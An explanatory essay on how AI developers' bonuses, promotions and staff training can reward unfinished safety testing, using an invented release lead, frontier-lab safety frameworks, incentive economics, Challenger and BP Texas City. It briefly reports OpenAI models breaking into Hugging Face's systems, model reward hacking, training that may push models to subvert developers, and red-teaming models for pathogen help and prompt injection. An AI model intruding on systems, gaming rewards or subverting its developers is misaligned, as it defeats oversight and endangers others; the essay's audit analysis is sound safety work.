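# How AI developers' pay, promotion and training can reward unsafe shortcuts, and how to audit for it

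## What it means to reward an unsafe shortcut

AI developers test a new model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before they release it. The tests take time, and the staff who run a release usually have a date to meet. If those staff gain pay, promotion or standing by meeting the date, and gain nothing or lose something by holding the model back, the company is in effect rewarding unsafe shortcuts, even if nobody there intends it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general alleged an internal culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. Culture is hard to audit, but rewards are easier because bonus plans and promotion records leave traces. An auditor first has to know, though, what would count as rewarding a shortcut.

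### A launch planned for Thursday

In an invented example, Ines leads releases at an AI developer. It is Monday, and a model is due to launch on Thursday, but one safety test is unfinished. In the test, a team of biologists tries to get past the model's refusals and obtain help with a dangerous pathogen. They have worked through 24 of 40 planned scenarios, found nothing alarming, and need two more weeks. The company's written rules require the test to finish before launch, but sales staff have promised customers the model on Thursday. Nobody has told Ines to skip anything, but her bonus depends on the quarter's launches, and the quarter ends on Friday.

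Her test is part of a longer sequence. The first step is model training, which adjusts an AI model's behaviour, often by scoring its outputs. The second is safety testing. The model must then pass a check, called the safety gate, before it can be released. The next step is the release decision, when someone with the authority makes the model available to users. Staff then monitor the model for problems while it is in use.

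Who decides at each point varies between companies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on every model in scope and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The panel can ask for a "deep dive", which is slower work such as having experts try to make the model misbehave, or running laboratory studies. Ines's unfinished test would be one of these. If the model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards, staff write a second report on those safeguards, and the panel recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate. But the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model and accepts whatever risk remains, and can do so without waiting for the panel. The board may reverse the decision. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI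 (2025) added that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out a different arrangement. In-house experts draft a Risk Report, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, are normally told of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway. The reports come out every three to six months, with extra analyses for markedly more capable models, so an auditor can't assume that each launch has its own report.

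A release can also happen entirely inside a company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment, external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves to the next. It says OpenAI "may" take its determinations to the advisory panel, which leaves open which of those reviews are compulsory. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation during training, before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its outputs.

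### The definitions, and what they leave out

Four terms now have something to attach to.

- A *reward structure* is everything staff value that depends on their conduct: pay, equity, promotion, praise, resources, and freedom from punishment.
- An *unsafe shortcut* is skipping, shortening or weakening a safety step so that the chance of harm rises beyond what the organisation's own standard allows.
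- A *waiver* is recorded permission to pass a safety gate without meeting its requirement.
- An *override* is a release that goes ahead while a recorded safety objection is still open.

If Ines marks the test as complete and launches, she has taken an unsafe shortcut with neither a waiver nor an override. If her vice-president signs a note allowing the launch with only 24 scenarios done, that is a waiver. If the lead biologist has filed an objection and the vice-president launches anyway, that is an override. The two often occur together, but an override can happen without a waiver, as when a model meets every written requirement and is launched despite an engineer's open objection about something nobody thought to require.

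OpenAI's 2025 framework has no procedure called a waiver. The closest thing to one is the chief executive's power to accept remaining risk. The framework also lets OpenAI lower the safeguard standard itself, rather than exempt a single model from it, if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the overall risk is not meaningfully higher, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

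A shortcut is defined against the organisation's own standard, so an auditor doesn't have to settle how safe AI ought to be before looking at anybody's bonus. But this also means that a company with a low standard will count as taking few shortcuts. The standard can also be hard to identify. OpenAI (2026) kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its internal practice when it published a separate document on its legal duties. But the framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a skipped test for anything smaller has to be judged by some other company rule. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, so a release has to be judged by the version in force that day.

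### Three things that look like shortcuts

An honest error can do the same damage as a deliberate shortcut. Suppose the biologists load an older version of the model by mistake and report that all forty scenarios were clean. This weakens a safety step and raises the chance of harm, but nobody chose it, and changing Ines's bonus would not have prevented it, though better tooling might have. The boundary between errors and shortcuts is a little blurry in practice, because if a company's errors keep favoring an on-time launch, somebody should ask why nobody double-checks welcome results.

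Dropping a useless step is not a shortcut either. In 2025 OpenAI stopped testing safeguards by re-running capability tests on the protected model, because it had come to regard the method as flawed. It now assesses each safeguard separately. This simplification seems justified, since the company learned little from the old step and replaced it with something better. It is harder to classify OpenAI's decision to give safety drills a lower priority in favour of continuous "red-teaming", or deliberate attack on its own safeguards. Red-teaming tests whether the safeguards hold, whereas a drill, in the ordinary sense of the word, tests whether people know what to do when they fail. Whether the change lost anything depends on what OpenAI's drills had been testing.

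For Ines, the equivalent would be finding that the last sixteen scenarios repeat the first twenty-four. If that is true, she could have written it down a month ago, and she would cut the scenarios even from a release with no deadline. A reason first found on the Monday before launch deserves a closer look, although it may still be good.

The last thing that can be mistaken for an unsafe shortcut is a risk openly accepted by someone with the authority to accept it. Every release carries some risk, and somebody has to decide whether it is small enough. If OpenAI's chief executive reads the panel's doubts, records why they don't outweigh the case for release, and launches, the decision has followed the framework's procedure. Others may think the decision terrible, but it is a shortcut under this definition only if the risk exceeds what the standard allows. Openness matters because the board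 can't review a decision that is hidden from it.

### An approver with a bonus

Now suppose the company's rules allow Ines's vice-president to waive an unfinished test if he judges that the missing part would not change the result. He reads the interim findings, writes down his reasons and signs on Wednesday. He gets his bonus only if the model launches this quarter. Is his waiver an unsafe shortcut?

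On paper, he did nothing wrong, because he had the authority to approve the release and used it openly. There is also a decent argument for not questioning his approval further. Nearly everyone senior enough to judge a release owns shares or hopes for a bonus, and disqualifying them all would leave the decision to people who know less. But his signature was required so that somebody competent would weigh the risk, and his financial stake in the decision is a reason to doubt that he did. His signature shows who took responsibility, but it is poor evidence that the risk stayed within the standard. To check that, the auditor has to go back to what he knew on Wednesday.

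The 24 clean results he had were weak evidence that the safeguard worked. Suppose that exactly one of the forty scenarios would break it, and that the biologists ran them in random order. The chance that the first 24 all came out clean is 16/40, or 40%. If exactly two scenarios would break it, the chance is (16/40) × (15/39), about 15%. If his note amounts to "no significant findings so far", he had no basis for the judgement that the rules required of him, and the auditor should record an unsafe shortcut despite the waiver. If he had checked that the remaining scenarios were near-repeats, the waiver may be sound. In both cases the bonus is a fault in the reward structure, because it makes good judgement hard to distinguish from luck.

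Anthropic addresses this worry for outsiders by barring any organisation that reviews its Risk Reports from holding a financial interest in the company. The same rule covers the individual reviewers and everyone above them in their reporting chain. The policy's list of governance measures has no matching rule for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decisions. A complete ban would hardly be workable for them, so it is more useful to ask how closely their pay depends on which way they decide. A bonus for launching by Friday is paid for meeting the deadline however the release turns out, whereas shares lose value if the release goes badly next year.

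### Where rewards reach people

Ines learned what her company values from training sessions, her performance reviews, and seeing who got promoted, not from its safety policy.

Employees learn which shortcuts a company will tolerate partly from staff training, including its instruction, drills and tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule that would suit a drill. When a monitoring system raises a top-priority alert about a model, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. If a developer practised such a rule using only false alarms, and trainers praised whoever cleared them fastest, its staff would become skilled at clearing alarms, even though the written rule was as strict as before.

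Here "training" and "reward" refer to people unless the text states otherwise. Both words also name steps in building a model, which causes confusion. OpenAI, for example, uses "reward hacking" to mean a model getting high scores in training without achieving the intended outcome. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a plan by the testing organisation Apollo Research to publish a report on "training incentives" at OpenAI. That phrase refers to whether model training encouraged models to subvert their developers, though it could be mistaken for staff bonuses.

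A performance review determines which work counts. Suppose Ines's review form has a line for launches but none for completed tests. If the biologists look hard and find nothing, which is the best possible result, their work appears on the form only as a two-week delay. This can happen even if nobody disapproves of testing, because the form has no place to record it. People then put less effort into the unrecorded work, which is a large part of why shortcuts are rewarded.

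Promotion works more slowly. People who are promoted for shipping on time become the next approvers, and their colleagues see what was rewarded. Appointments can also act as rewards. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, names its chair, and may reappoint members. Members may value their seats, and the decision-maker can decline to renew them, so reappointment is part of the reward structure. This isn't evidence that anyone has lost a seat for being cautious, but an auditor should look at who left and why.

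### The cost of waiting

Thursday may still be the right answer, because caution can delay work and use a lot of computing. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July 2026, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI reported great cost and delay to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring needed roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. It gave safety and alignment work priority for the new, more secure systems, which implies that the restrictions had delayed some of that work too.

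Anthropic argues more broadly in its policy that if one developer pauses while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. That could be right, but anyone with a launch bonus has a reason to welcome the argument, and nobody can tell from the argument alone whether the bonus has swayed the person making it.

So speed is not in itself a fault. OpenAI adopted automated tests partly to keep up with more frequent releases, and plans periodic deep dives to confirm that the quick tests still measure what they should. If the deep dives happen and confirm this, the company has saved time with little or no loss of safety. An auditor looks for a reward that distorts judgement, and can test for one by imagining the same evidence with a different reward. Would Ines still launch on Thursday if she would get the same bonus for launching two weeks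 later? If she would wait, the bonus is driving her decision. If she would launch anyway, any complaint is about her judgement or the standard.

The same experiment applies to excessive caution. A safety reviewer who is blamed for every incident but never for a delay has good reason to demand a third repeat of a test, even when it would reveal nothing new. Nobody can rerun Ines's week with a different bonus, but an auditor can compare how many tests were unfinished in her company's other releases just before and just after the end of a quarter.

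## How a shortcut comes to pay off for the person who takes it

Ines's bonus may lead her to skip tests, even though nobody designed it to. So may the fact that the last few launches went fine. Managers can reward a shortcut, often without meaning to, and a shortcut can also come to seem harmless because people have taken it before and nothing bad happened. Either can leave a test unfinished, but what staff have learned from experience appears in no contract, so an auditor who reads only pay plans will miss it.

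### Rewarding A, hoping for B

The management scholar Steven Kerr argued in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995, first published in 1975) that people find out which activities earn rewards and then do them, or pretend to, often to the near exclusion of everything else. His list of common follies includes two that Ines would recognise. Managers hope for a commitment to quality but reward "shipping on schedule, even with defects". They also hope to hear bad news early but reward people who bring good news, whether or not it is true.

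In one of his examples, an insurance company wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers who received too little complained, while those who received too much often kept quiet, so new clerks soon learned an informal rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!" The annual raises secured good attendance but did little for accuracy. An outstanding clerk got 5%, an ordinary one 4%, and one guilty of gross negligence 3%, but a clerk who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole raise. The accuracy measure failed because it registered underpayments but not overpayments. A developer has the same problem if it counts late launches and customer complaints but not tests that ended too early.

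Kerr blames this partly on managers' preference for simple numbers and partly on their habit of rewarding the most visible work. He also allows that some managers are hypocrites who are getting the behaviour they want and only claim to want something else. An auditor should keep that possibility open, because explaining the folly to such managers would not change what they reward.

Most of Kerr's evidence is anecdotal. His best figures come from Broward County, Florida, where psychiatrists who examined an elderly or disabled person for the court earned $325 if they judged the person incapacitated and $125 if they didn't. In 1993, 570 of 598 completed cases (95%) ended in a finding of incapacity. Families may bring only fairly clear cases to court, which could also explain the high rate. Without a similar county that paid a flat fee for comparison, nobody can tell how much the extra $200 affected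 the findings.

Boettger and Greer (1994) accepted Kerr's examples but denied that they were follies. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, they argued that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and may need to reward one while hoping for the other. A developer could say that it pays for launches because staff need an incentive to launch, and relies on its safety gate and its biologists' professional pride to keep those launches safe. I think this defence works only if the gate still stops unsafe launches when staff are rewarded for launching, which is what an auditor is there to check.

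Kerr admits that some employees do their jobs well without any formal reward, in which case the manager is "only a fortunate bystander". His idea of a reward system was also broader than pay. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticizes later research on accounting and control for increasingly reducing the idea to incentive pay plans and neglecting the other ways companies influence conduct.

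### Why unmeasured work can fall to zero

Kerr's essay leaves open how large a bonus must be to do damage. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom built a model in which any bonus is enough. They studied what economists now call the multitask problem: when managers measure and reward one task but not another, workers shift effort to the measured one.

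Suppose Ines spends *m* hours a week on launch work, which her company can measure, and *u* hours checking the safety tests, which it can't.

- Her pay is linear. She gets a fixed salary *b*, plus a rate *a* for each unit of measured output, so on average she earns *b* + *am*.
- Her effort has a personal cost, C(*m* + *u*), which depends only on the total. An hour of checking tires her exactly as much as an hour of launch work.
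- Luck also affects the measured output, which makes her pay uncertain. If she dislikes risk, that uncertainty is worth ½*ra*²σ² less to her, where *r* is the strength of her dislike and σ² is the variance of the luck.

She chooses her hours to make *b* + *am* − C(*m* + *u*) − ½*ra*²σ² as large as possible. The last term doesn't depend on how she spends her time, so it doesn't affect her choice. If she moves one hour from checking to launch work, her total hours stay the same, so she is no more tired, but she earns *a* more. The same is true of each further hour, so she keeps moving hours until *u* is zero, even if *a* is only one cent.

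Without a bonus, however, Ines divides her time as her manager asks, because she has no preference of her own. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and begin to mind only beyond that point, so on a flat salary she works up to that point.

As an invented example, suppose her cost of effort is (*m* + *u* − 40)²/2, so that she is content to work 40 hours. On a flat salary, she might spend 25 hours on launch work and 15 on checking. If the company offers a bonus of 10 per hour of launch work, in the same units as her effort cost, she adds hours until the next one costs her 10, which happens at 50 hours. She spends all 50 on the launch and none on checking. A manager who looks only at measured output sees it double from 25 to 50 and concludes that the bonus is working.

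Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if a job is worthless without some of the unmeasured effort, the best bonus rate is zero, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. They use this to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely pay extra for finishing on time, although delays are frequent and can be miserable for the owner, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. They argue that commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, whereas a homeowner can't easily measure attention to detail and would get a punctual, careless job. They also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design, which would make a deadline meaningless. If their own explanation is right, a bonus for punctual launches is least dangerous at a company that can tell good testing from bad.

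The remedy in this model is to weaken the incentive on the measured task, which reduces output. In the invented example, the company gives up ten hours of work a week and half of its launch work to get 15 hours of checking. It also has to trust Ines to divide her time as asked, though a real person on a flat salary may prefer the more exciting task. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and hard-to-measure tasks in another with weak ones. Ines's company has already done half of this, since the biologists run the test. But Ines can still decide how long to wait for them, so her bonus still affects their work.

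How far should anyone trust the prediction that testing falls to zero? It depends on the assumption that hours are perfectly interchangeable, and most professionals would do some checking whatever their bonus. A more general version of the model allows for this. If Ines is indifferent to risk and does at least some checking unpaid, the best bonus rate is

*a* = B*m* − B*u* × *k*

where B*m* is the value to the company of one more hour of launch work, B*u* is the value of one more hour of checking, and *k* is the number of hours of checking that each extra hour of launch work drives out. (In the paper, *k* is a ratio of two second derivatives of the cost function.) Suppose an hour of launch work is worth $100, an hour of checking is worth $300, and each extra launch hour drives out half an hour of checking. The best rate is then 100 − 150 = −$50, so the company shouldn't pay for extra launch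 work at all, valuable as that work is. If launch work instead makes checking easier, perhaps because both use the same automated tools, *k* is negative and a launch bonus produces more checking as well. So an auditor can't condemn a launch bonus from the pay plan alone, and needs to find out what it displaces.

Staff can also raise their measured performance without doing the work it is meant to reflect. Holmstrom and Milgrom recall a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Ines could do something similar by marking the test complete with only 24 of 40 scenarios done.

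### A prize for coming first

Promotion adds a different pressure because it usually depends on outperforming other candidates. In another invented example, five release leads compete for one director's job, which goes to whoever has the highest score for the year. A lead who finishes every test scores 100. A lead who cuts tests short has a 50% chance of a smooth year, which scores 120, and a 50% chance of having to withdraw a model, which scores 60. Cutting tests short therefore scores 90 on average, 10 less than finishing them.

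If all five leads are careful, they tie, and each has a 20% chance of the job. If one cuts tests while the other four stay careful, that lead's chance rises to 50%, which gives the others a reason to follow. Once everyone else is cutting tests, a lead who stays careful wins only if the other four all have a bad year, a 1-in-16 chance. When all five cut tests, each is back at 20%, and the company has a lower average score and more withdrawn models.

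The gamble makes sense for a lead because only first place is rewarded, so coming last is no worse than coming second. If the company promoted all but the worst of the five, a careful lead among careful colleagues would have an 80% chance of promotion and a gambler 50%, so caution would be the better choice. An auditor therefore needs to know how many people compete for each post as well as the promotion criteria. A large gap between the winner's reward and everyone else's can also discourage leads from helping each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite the economist Edward Lazear's argument that firms should have smaller differences in pay where cooperation among workers matters.

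Real shortcuts are often more tempting than this one, because the failure they risk is less than 50% likely and may come years after the promotion.

### The sum on Ines's desk

Suppose Ines gets $50,000 for launching on time. Skipping the rest of the test adds a 1% chance of a serious failure. If the model fails, there is a 20% chance that investigators trace the failure to her decision, and in that case she loses $500,000 in pay and future earnings. Her expected loss is

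0.01 × 0.20 × $500,000 = $1,000

so the shortcut is worth $49,000 to her. The company, meanwhile, gains $300,000 from launching punctually. But a failure would cost it $100 million, and 1% of that is $1 million. On average the shortcut loses the company $700,000, even before it has paid her bonus.

The company should refuse the shortcut if it adds more than a 0.3% chance of failure, because at 0.3% the expected damage equals the $300,000 gain. Ines's bonus covers her own expected loss until that chance reaches 50%. Between 0.3% and 50%, she has a financial incentive to launch when the company should want her to wait.

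Better investigations alone wouldn't close this gap. Even if every failure were traced to her, her expected loss would be only $5,000, a tenth of the bonus. If 20% of failures were traced, the penalty would have to be $25 million to offset the bonus, and few people have that much money.

Ines may care about the people a bad model could hurt, and most people in her position probably do. The calculation deliberately leaves out this concern to show that it has to outweigh a financial incentive of $49,000 every quarter.

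The sum also assumes that she knows the chance of failure is 1%, but nobody has told her that. She has only her memory of previous launches to judge it by.

### Learning that the failure never comes

People treat rare events differently when they learn about them from experience instead of reading the odds. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which 100 students at the Technion in Haifa made choices between two gambles. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities on a screen. The other half saw only two unlabelled buttons. Each press drew one outcome from the gamble behind that button, and the students could press as often as they liked before making one choice for real money. Each student got three of the six problems, so 25 people in each group faced each problem.

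In the problem that most resembles a safety shortcut, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Taking the certain loss is like finishing a test, and it is slightly smaller than the gamble's average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36% risked the large loss, compared with 72% of those who had learned by pressing buttons.

In all six problems, the two groups' choices differed in the direction expected if experience makes people give rare events too little weight. The average difference was 36 percentage points, and five of the six differences were statistically significant.

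The students' small samples explain much of this. They typically drew about 15 times per problem, split between the two buttons, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its true probability implied. Small samples tend to produce this result by chance. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% event, they should see it twice on average, but 392 of them will see it once or never, while 323 will see it three times or more. When a gamble's rare event was bad, students who had seen it less often than expected chose that gamble 92% of the time, compared with 50% for students who had seen it at least as often as expected.

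Critics replied that this might be sampling error, in which people judge sensibly from unlucky samples. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) argues that sampling error isn't the whole explanation. If staff underestimate a risk only because they haven't seen the failure, a developer ought to be able to help a lot by telling them the true odds. But that won't be enough if experience also makes a known risk feel smaller.

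The students' situation was very different from a model release. The stakes were tiny (32 points were worth 64 cents), the students knew they were gambling, and nobody else could get hurt. But an experienced release lead has hardly more outcomes to learn from than the students did, because at one launch a quarter she sees only 20 launches in five years.

### What twenty clean releases prove

Suppose Ines's company has launched 20 models with unfinished tests and has had no serious failure. If each launch carried a 1% chance of failure, the probability of such a clean record would be 0.99 to the 20th power, or 82%. If each carried five times that risk, the probability would still be 0.95 to the 20th power, or 36%.

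The clean record is some evidence for the lower failure rate. Someone who initially thought the two rates were equally likely should now consider the lower one about 70% likely. But even a failure rate of 10% would produce a clean record about one time in eight. To rule out a 1% rate at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need roughly 300 clean launches. These calculations also assume that the launches are alike, but a new model may be able to do things that the last 20 couldn't.

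If the shortcut fails 1% of the time, a lead who takes it 20 times has an 82% chance of having no failures. That lead would end up with $1 million in bonuses and a sincere belief that the test was never needed.

### Near misses that count as successes

Staff could learn about risk from near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but by chance did not. But people often draw the wrong lesson from them. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argued that organisations learn from obvious failures but find it harder to learn from near misses, because managers judge them to be successes.

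In their second experiment, two groups of people received the same data about past failures. Only one group also read a paragraph about near misses, so a difference between the groups' choices could be attributed to that paragraph. The researchers later worked with Matthew Cronin on cases such as a hurricane and an oil rig threatened by a storm. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes their conclusion that people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then underestimate the danger and make riskier decisions.

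How people interpret an outcome matters, because the same outcome can support two interpretations. Suppose Ines launches on Thursday, and a week later the biologists find that scenario 31 gets past the model's refusals. The logs show that no user happened to try it. Her vice-president can say that the launch went fine and the gap is now closed, or he can say that for a week the only protection was that nobody thought of scenario 31. Both are true, but only the second gives anyone a reason to finish the next test.

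AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, says in *Interpreting Near Misses* that research unequivocally shows people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. That seems a bit too strong, since Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) set out to explain in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* when a near miss produces complacency and when it produces action. Still, reassurance seems to be the more common response, and a launch bonus encourages it, because the company pays Ines the same for the week of scenario 31 as it would for a week without it.

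### How NASA came to accept the damage

The best-documented case of people coming to accept a danger is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, which killed seven astronauts. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used interviews and an archive of more than 200,000 documents to reconstruct nearly ten years of decisions about the solid rocket booster joint that failed. She summarises her findings in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*.

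She called this cycle the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a standard because earlier ones did no visible harm.

1. A shuttle came back with damage to a booster, which the engineers' original predictions had not allowed for.
2. The engineers and managers responsible for the boosters treated the damage as an increased risk.
3. They ran tests and calculations, found what looked like a local cause, and fixed it.
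4. They classified the remaining risk as acceptable and defended that judgement before several levels of critical review.
5. The shuttle flew again, usually without booster damage, and the accepted damage became part of the background against which they judged the next incident.

Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers added heat-resistant putty to help the O-rings, the seals in the booster joints. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to see the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk.

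No single step was absurd. The shuttle was a new design, everyone expected technical problems, and the damage came in small increments that seemed unrelated. Concern about cost and schedule discouraged the group from stopping flights for the long tests that might have explained the joints' behavior. Following every procedure also reassured the group that its conclusions were correct. Senior reviewers could have broken the cycle, but the shuttle had 60 million parts, and they could question only what the group showed them.

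On the evening of January 27, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida held a telephone conference because the next morning was forecast to be unusually cold. The contractor's engineers recommended against launching. They had rushed to finish before midnight, when expensive preparations would begin, and had sent out their charts without checking them together. NASA managers found errors that weakened the argument and criticized it harshly. The contractor's staff then left the line to confer, and its administrators overruled the engineers and returned to recommend launching. Nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected. All but one of those engineers expected more damage but no catastrophe. The one who feared the worst had kept silent on the call, following NASA's norms about who could speak.

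After the disaster, two investigators who weren't engineers plotted temperature against booster damage for every launch, and the link was plain. The engineers already had the data before the launch. Vaughan argues that it makes sense to demand rigorous numbers from people who want to launch, but that in NASA's culture people who wanted to stop had to provide them too, when the worries of the experts closest to the hardware should have been enough. In safety testing at Ines's company, the equivalent question is whether she must show that the model is safe or the biologists must show that it is dangerous.

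An audit of NASA's records might have missed all this. The contractor's final recommendation was to fly, so an auditor who counted overrides might have found no open objection. Counting waivers would have led to the opposite error, by making staff who had followed the rules look reckless. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's observation that members of the presidential commission made this mistake, taking NASA's formal waiver process for a reckless waiving of requirements.

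### Vaughan's case against the calculating manager

Vaughan concluded that the Challenger disaster came from mistake, not misconduct. When she checked the supposed rule violations against NASA's own procedures, she found that the managers had complied. She therefore rejects what she calls the "amoral calculator" model. In that previously accepted explanation, managers under schedule pressure weighed the risks and benefits and knowingly broke safety rules. Schedule pressure still matters a great deal in her account, but it worked earlier, by shaping which options people saw as reasonable.

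If she is right, many people never do the sum on Ines's desk. A penalty can't deter somebody who doesn't think they are doing anything wrong. A review Vaughan cites looked at 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

I find Vaughan's account convincing for the engineers, whose paperwork from before the disaster shows them honestly persuading themselves. It is less convincing for the contractor's administrators, who reversed their own experts in one evening. Their compliance with the rules doesn't show what they were thinking, because a calculating manager would also follow the rules on paper. Vaughan accepts that such calculation does occur. In the case of the Ford Pinto, a car with a design flaw, Ford officials compared the cost of a redesign with the expected deaths, valued at $200,000 each, and went ahead with production. She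 suggests that even they may have seen this calculation as ordinary good business.

Vaughan (2015), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, saw a similar process behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, and the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI products in 2025. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, links Rehberger's essay to his own worry about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. He asks whether anyone will care as long as no such attack has caused spectacular economic harm.

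This argument rests on an analogy rather than on measurements of what developers do, but the analogy may understate the problem in one respect. NASA's engineers could inspect the boosters that came back, whereas a successful attack on an AI product may go unnoticed.

### Telling the two apart

Rewards and experience can both lead someone to leave a test unfinished, but they should produce different evidence. The following predictions are inferences from the accounts above.

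| What to look at | If rewards drive the shortcut | If experience drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Shortcuts cluster before bonus dates and promotion rounds | They increase slowly, whatever the date |
| Paperwork | Reasons are vague, missing or written afterwards | Reasons are open and detailed, and cite earlier releases |
| People | Those with most to gain from a launch take the most shortcuts | Veterans are calm, and newcomers and outsiders are alarmed |
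| The company removes the bonus | Shortcuts fall by the next deadline | Little changes |
| The company adds penalties | Shortcuts fall, or staff hide them better | Little changes, because staff think they are complying |
| Staff learn the true failure rate | Little changes while the bonus outweighs the risk | Shortcuts fall, at least for a while |

People's response to a visible failure is a poor way to tell whether they learned from it or just reacted to a change in rewards. OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face break-in fits both explanations, because the failure was visible and also suddenly made carrying on less rewarding.

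The two will often work in sequence. A bonus leads somebody to launch with a test unfinished, the launch goes well, and the next lead cites it as a precedent. After enough repetitions nobody needs the bonus, because launching after 24 of 40 test scenarios has become normal. If the company then abolishes the bonus and nothing changes, that doesn't prove the bonus was harmless, because the company may have removed it too late. Replacing the staff may not help either, since the new people inherit the same precedents. So one of the most useful records an auditor can ask for is from the first launch with an unfinished test, when somebody had to justify it without earlier successes to cite.

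## What accident investigations found about pay, promotion and training

Ines is invented, and most of the people in Vaughan's account of Challenger believed they were following the rules. Investigators of four other failures found clearer evidence of a reward: a bonus formula, a launch date, a clause in a sales contract, and text messages containing exam answers. They varied widely in how firmly they tied the reward to the outcome. Because they all started from a known failure and worked backwards, their reports are a poor guide to how often such rewards do harm.

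### A refinery with its "best ever" injury rate

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for over three hours without letting any out, until it overflowed and a vapour cloud formed. The cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

*Refinery Explosion and Fire* (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2007) describes several shortcuts taken before the explosion. Managers knew that three pieces of equipment on the tower were faulty, including its liquid-level instrument, but the start-up went ahead without repairs. They also skipped a required review that would have cleared non-essential people from the area. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or around trailers near the unit.

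In the refinery's bonus plan, cost categories carried 50% of the weight and safety carried 10%. If payouts followed those weights in proportion, losing a fifth of the cost score would reduce a site's bonus as much as scoring zero on safety. In 2003 and 2004 the safety share depended entirely on the annual rate of recordable injuries per 100 workers. The official version of that rate leaves out deaths, and BP's own version counted a death the same as an injury. Both versions mostly reflect common accidents such as falls and are a poor measure of process safety, the industry's term for preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases. Senior managers' personal performance contracts also had no measure of process safety, and typically gave health, safety and the environment less than 20% of the weight.

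The investigators reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews. Their best evidence that the bonus formula mattered is the closure rate for "action items", the tasks that staff must complete to fix known process-safety problems. The refinery closed 95% of them in 2002 and 79% in 2004, when the target was 90%. The process safety manager said the rate had fallen since 2003, when the measure dropped out of the formula. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts such a fall. But the refinery also had five plant managers between 2001 and 2003, a reorganisation in 2004, and constant budget pressure. Two years' figures from one site aren't enough to separate the effects of these from the effect of the bonus formula.

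The injury rate also influenced executives above the refinery. In July 2004 the site reported a "best ever" rate to the head of BP's refining business. Three workers died at the refinery that year. A BP vice-president for safety said executives had considered intervening further but did not, because injury rates had improved. Shortly before the explosion, the refinery's head congratulated his supervisors on safety work that had persuaded a superior to raise the site's bonus scores.

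After a furnace fire did $30 million of damage in March 2004, an internal BP team wrote, "The incentives used in this workplace may encourage hiding mistakes." Consultants then surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112, and reported in January 2005 that the site recognised and rewarded production and budget compliance before anything else. They also found that managers watched injuries more closely than equipment because an injury counted against the manager on duty, whereas the results of neglected maintenance might arrive "on someone else's watch". The refinery had gone through nine plant managers since 1997, so a manager could usually expect to have left by then.

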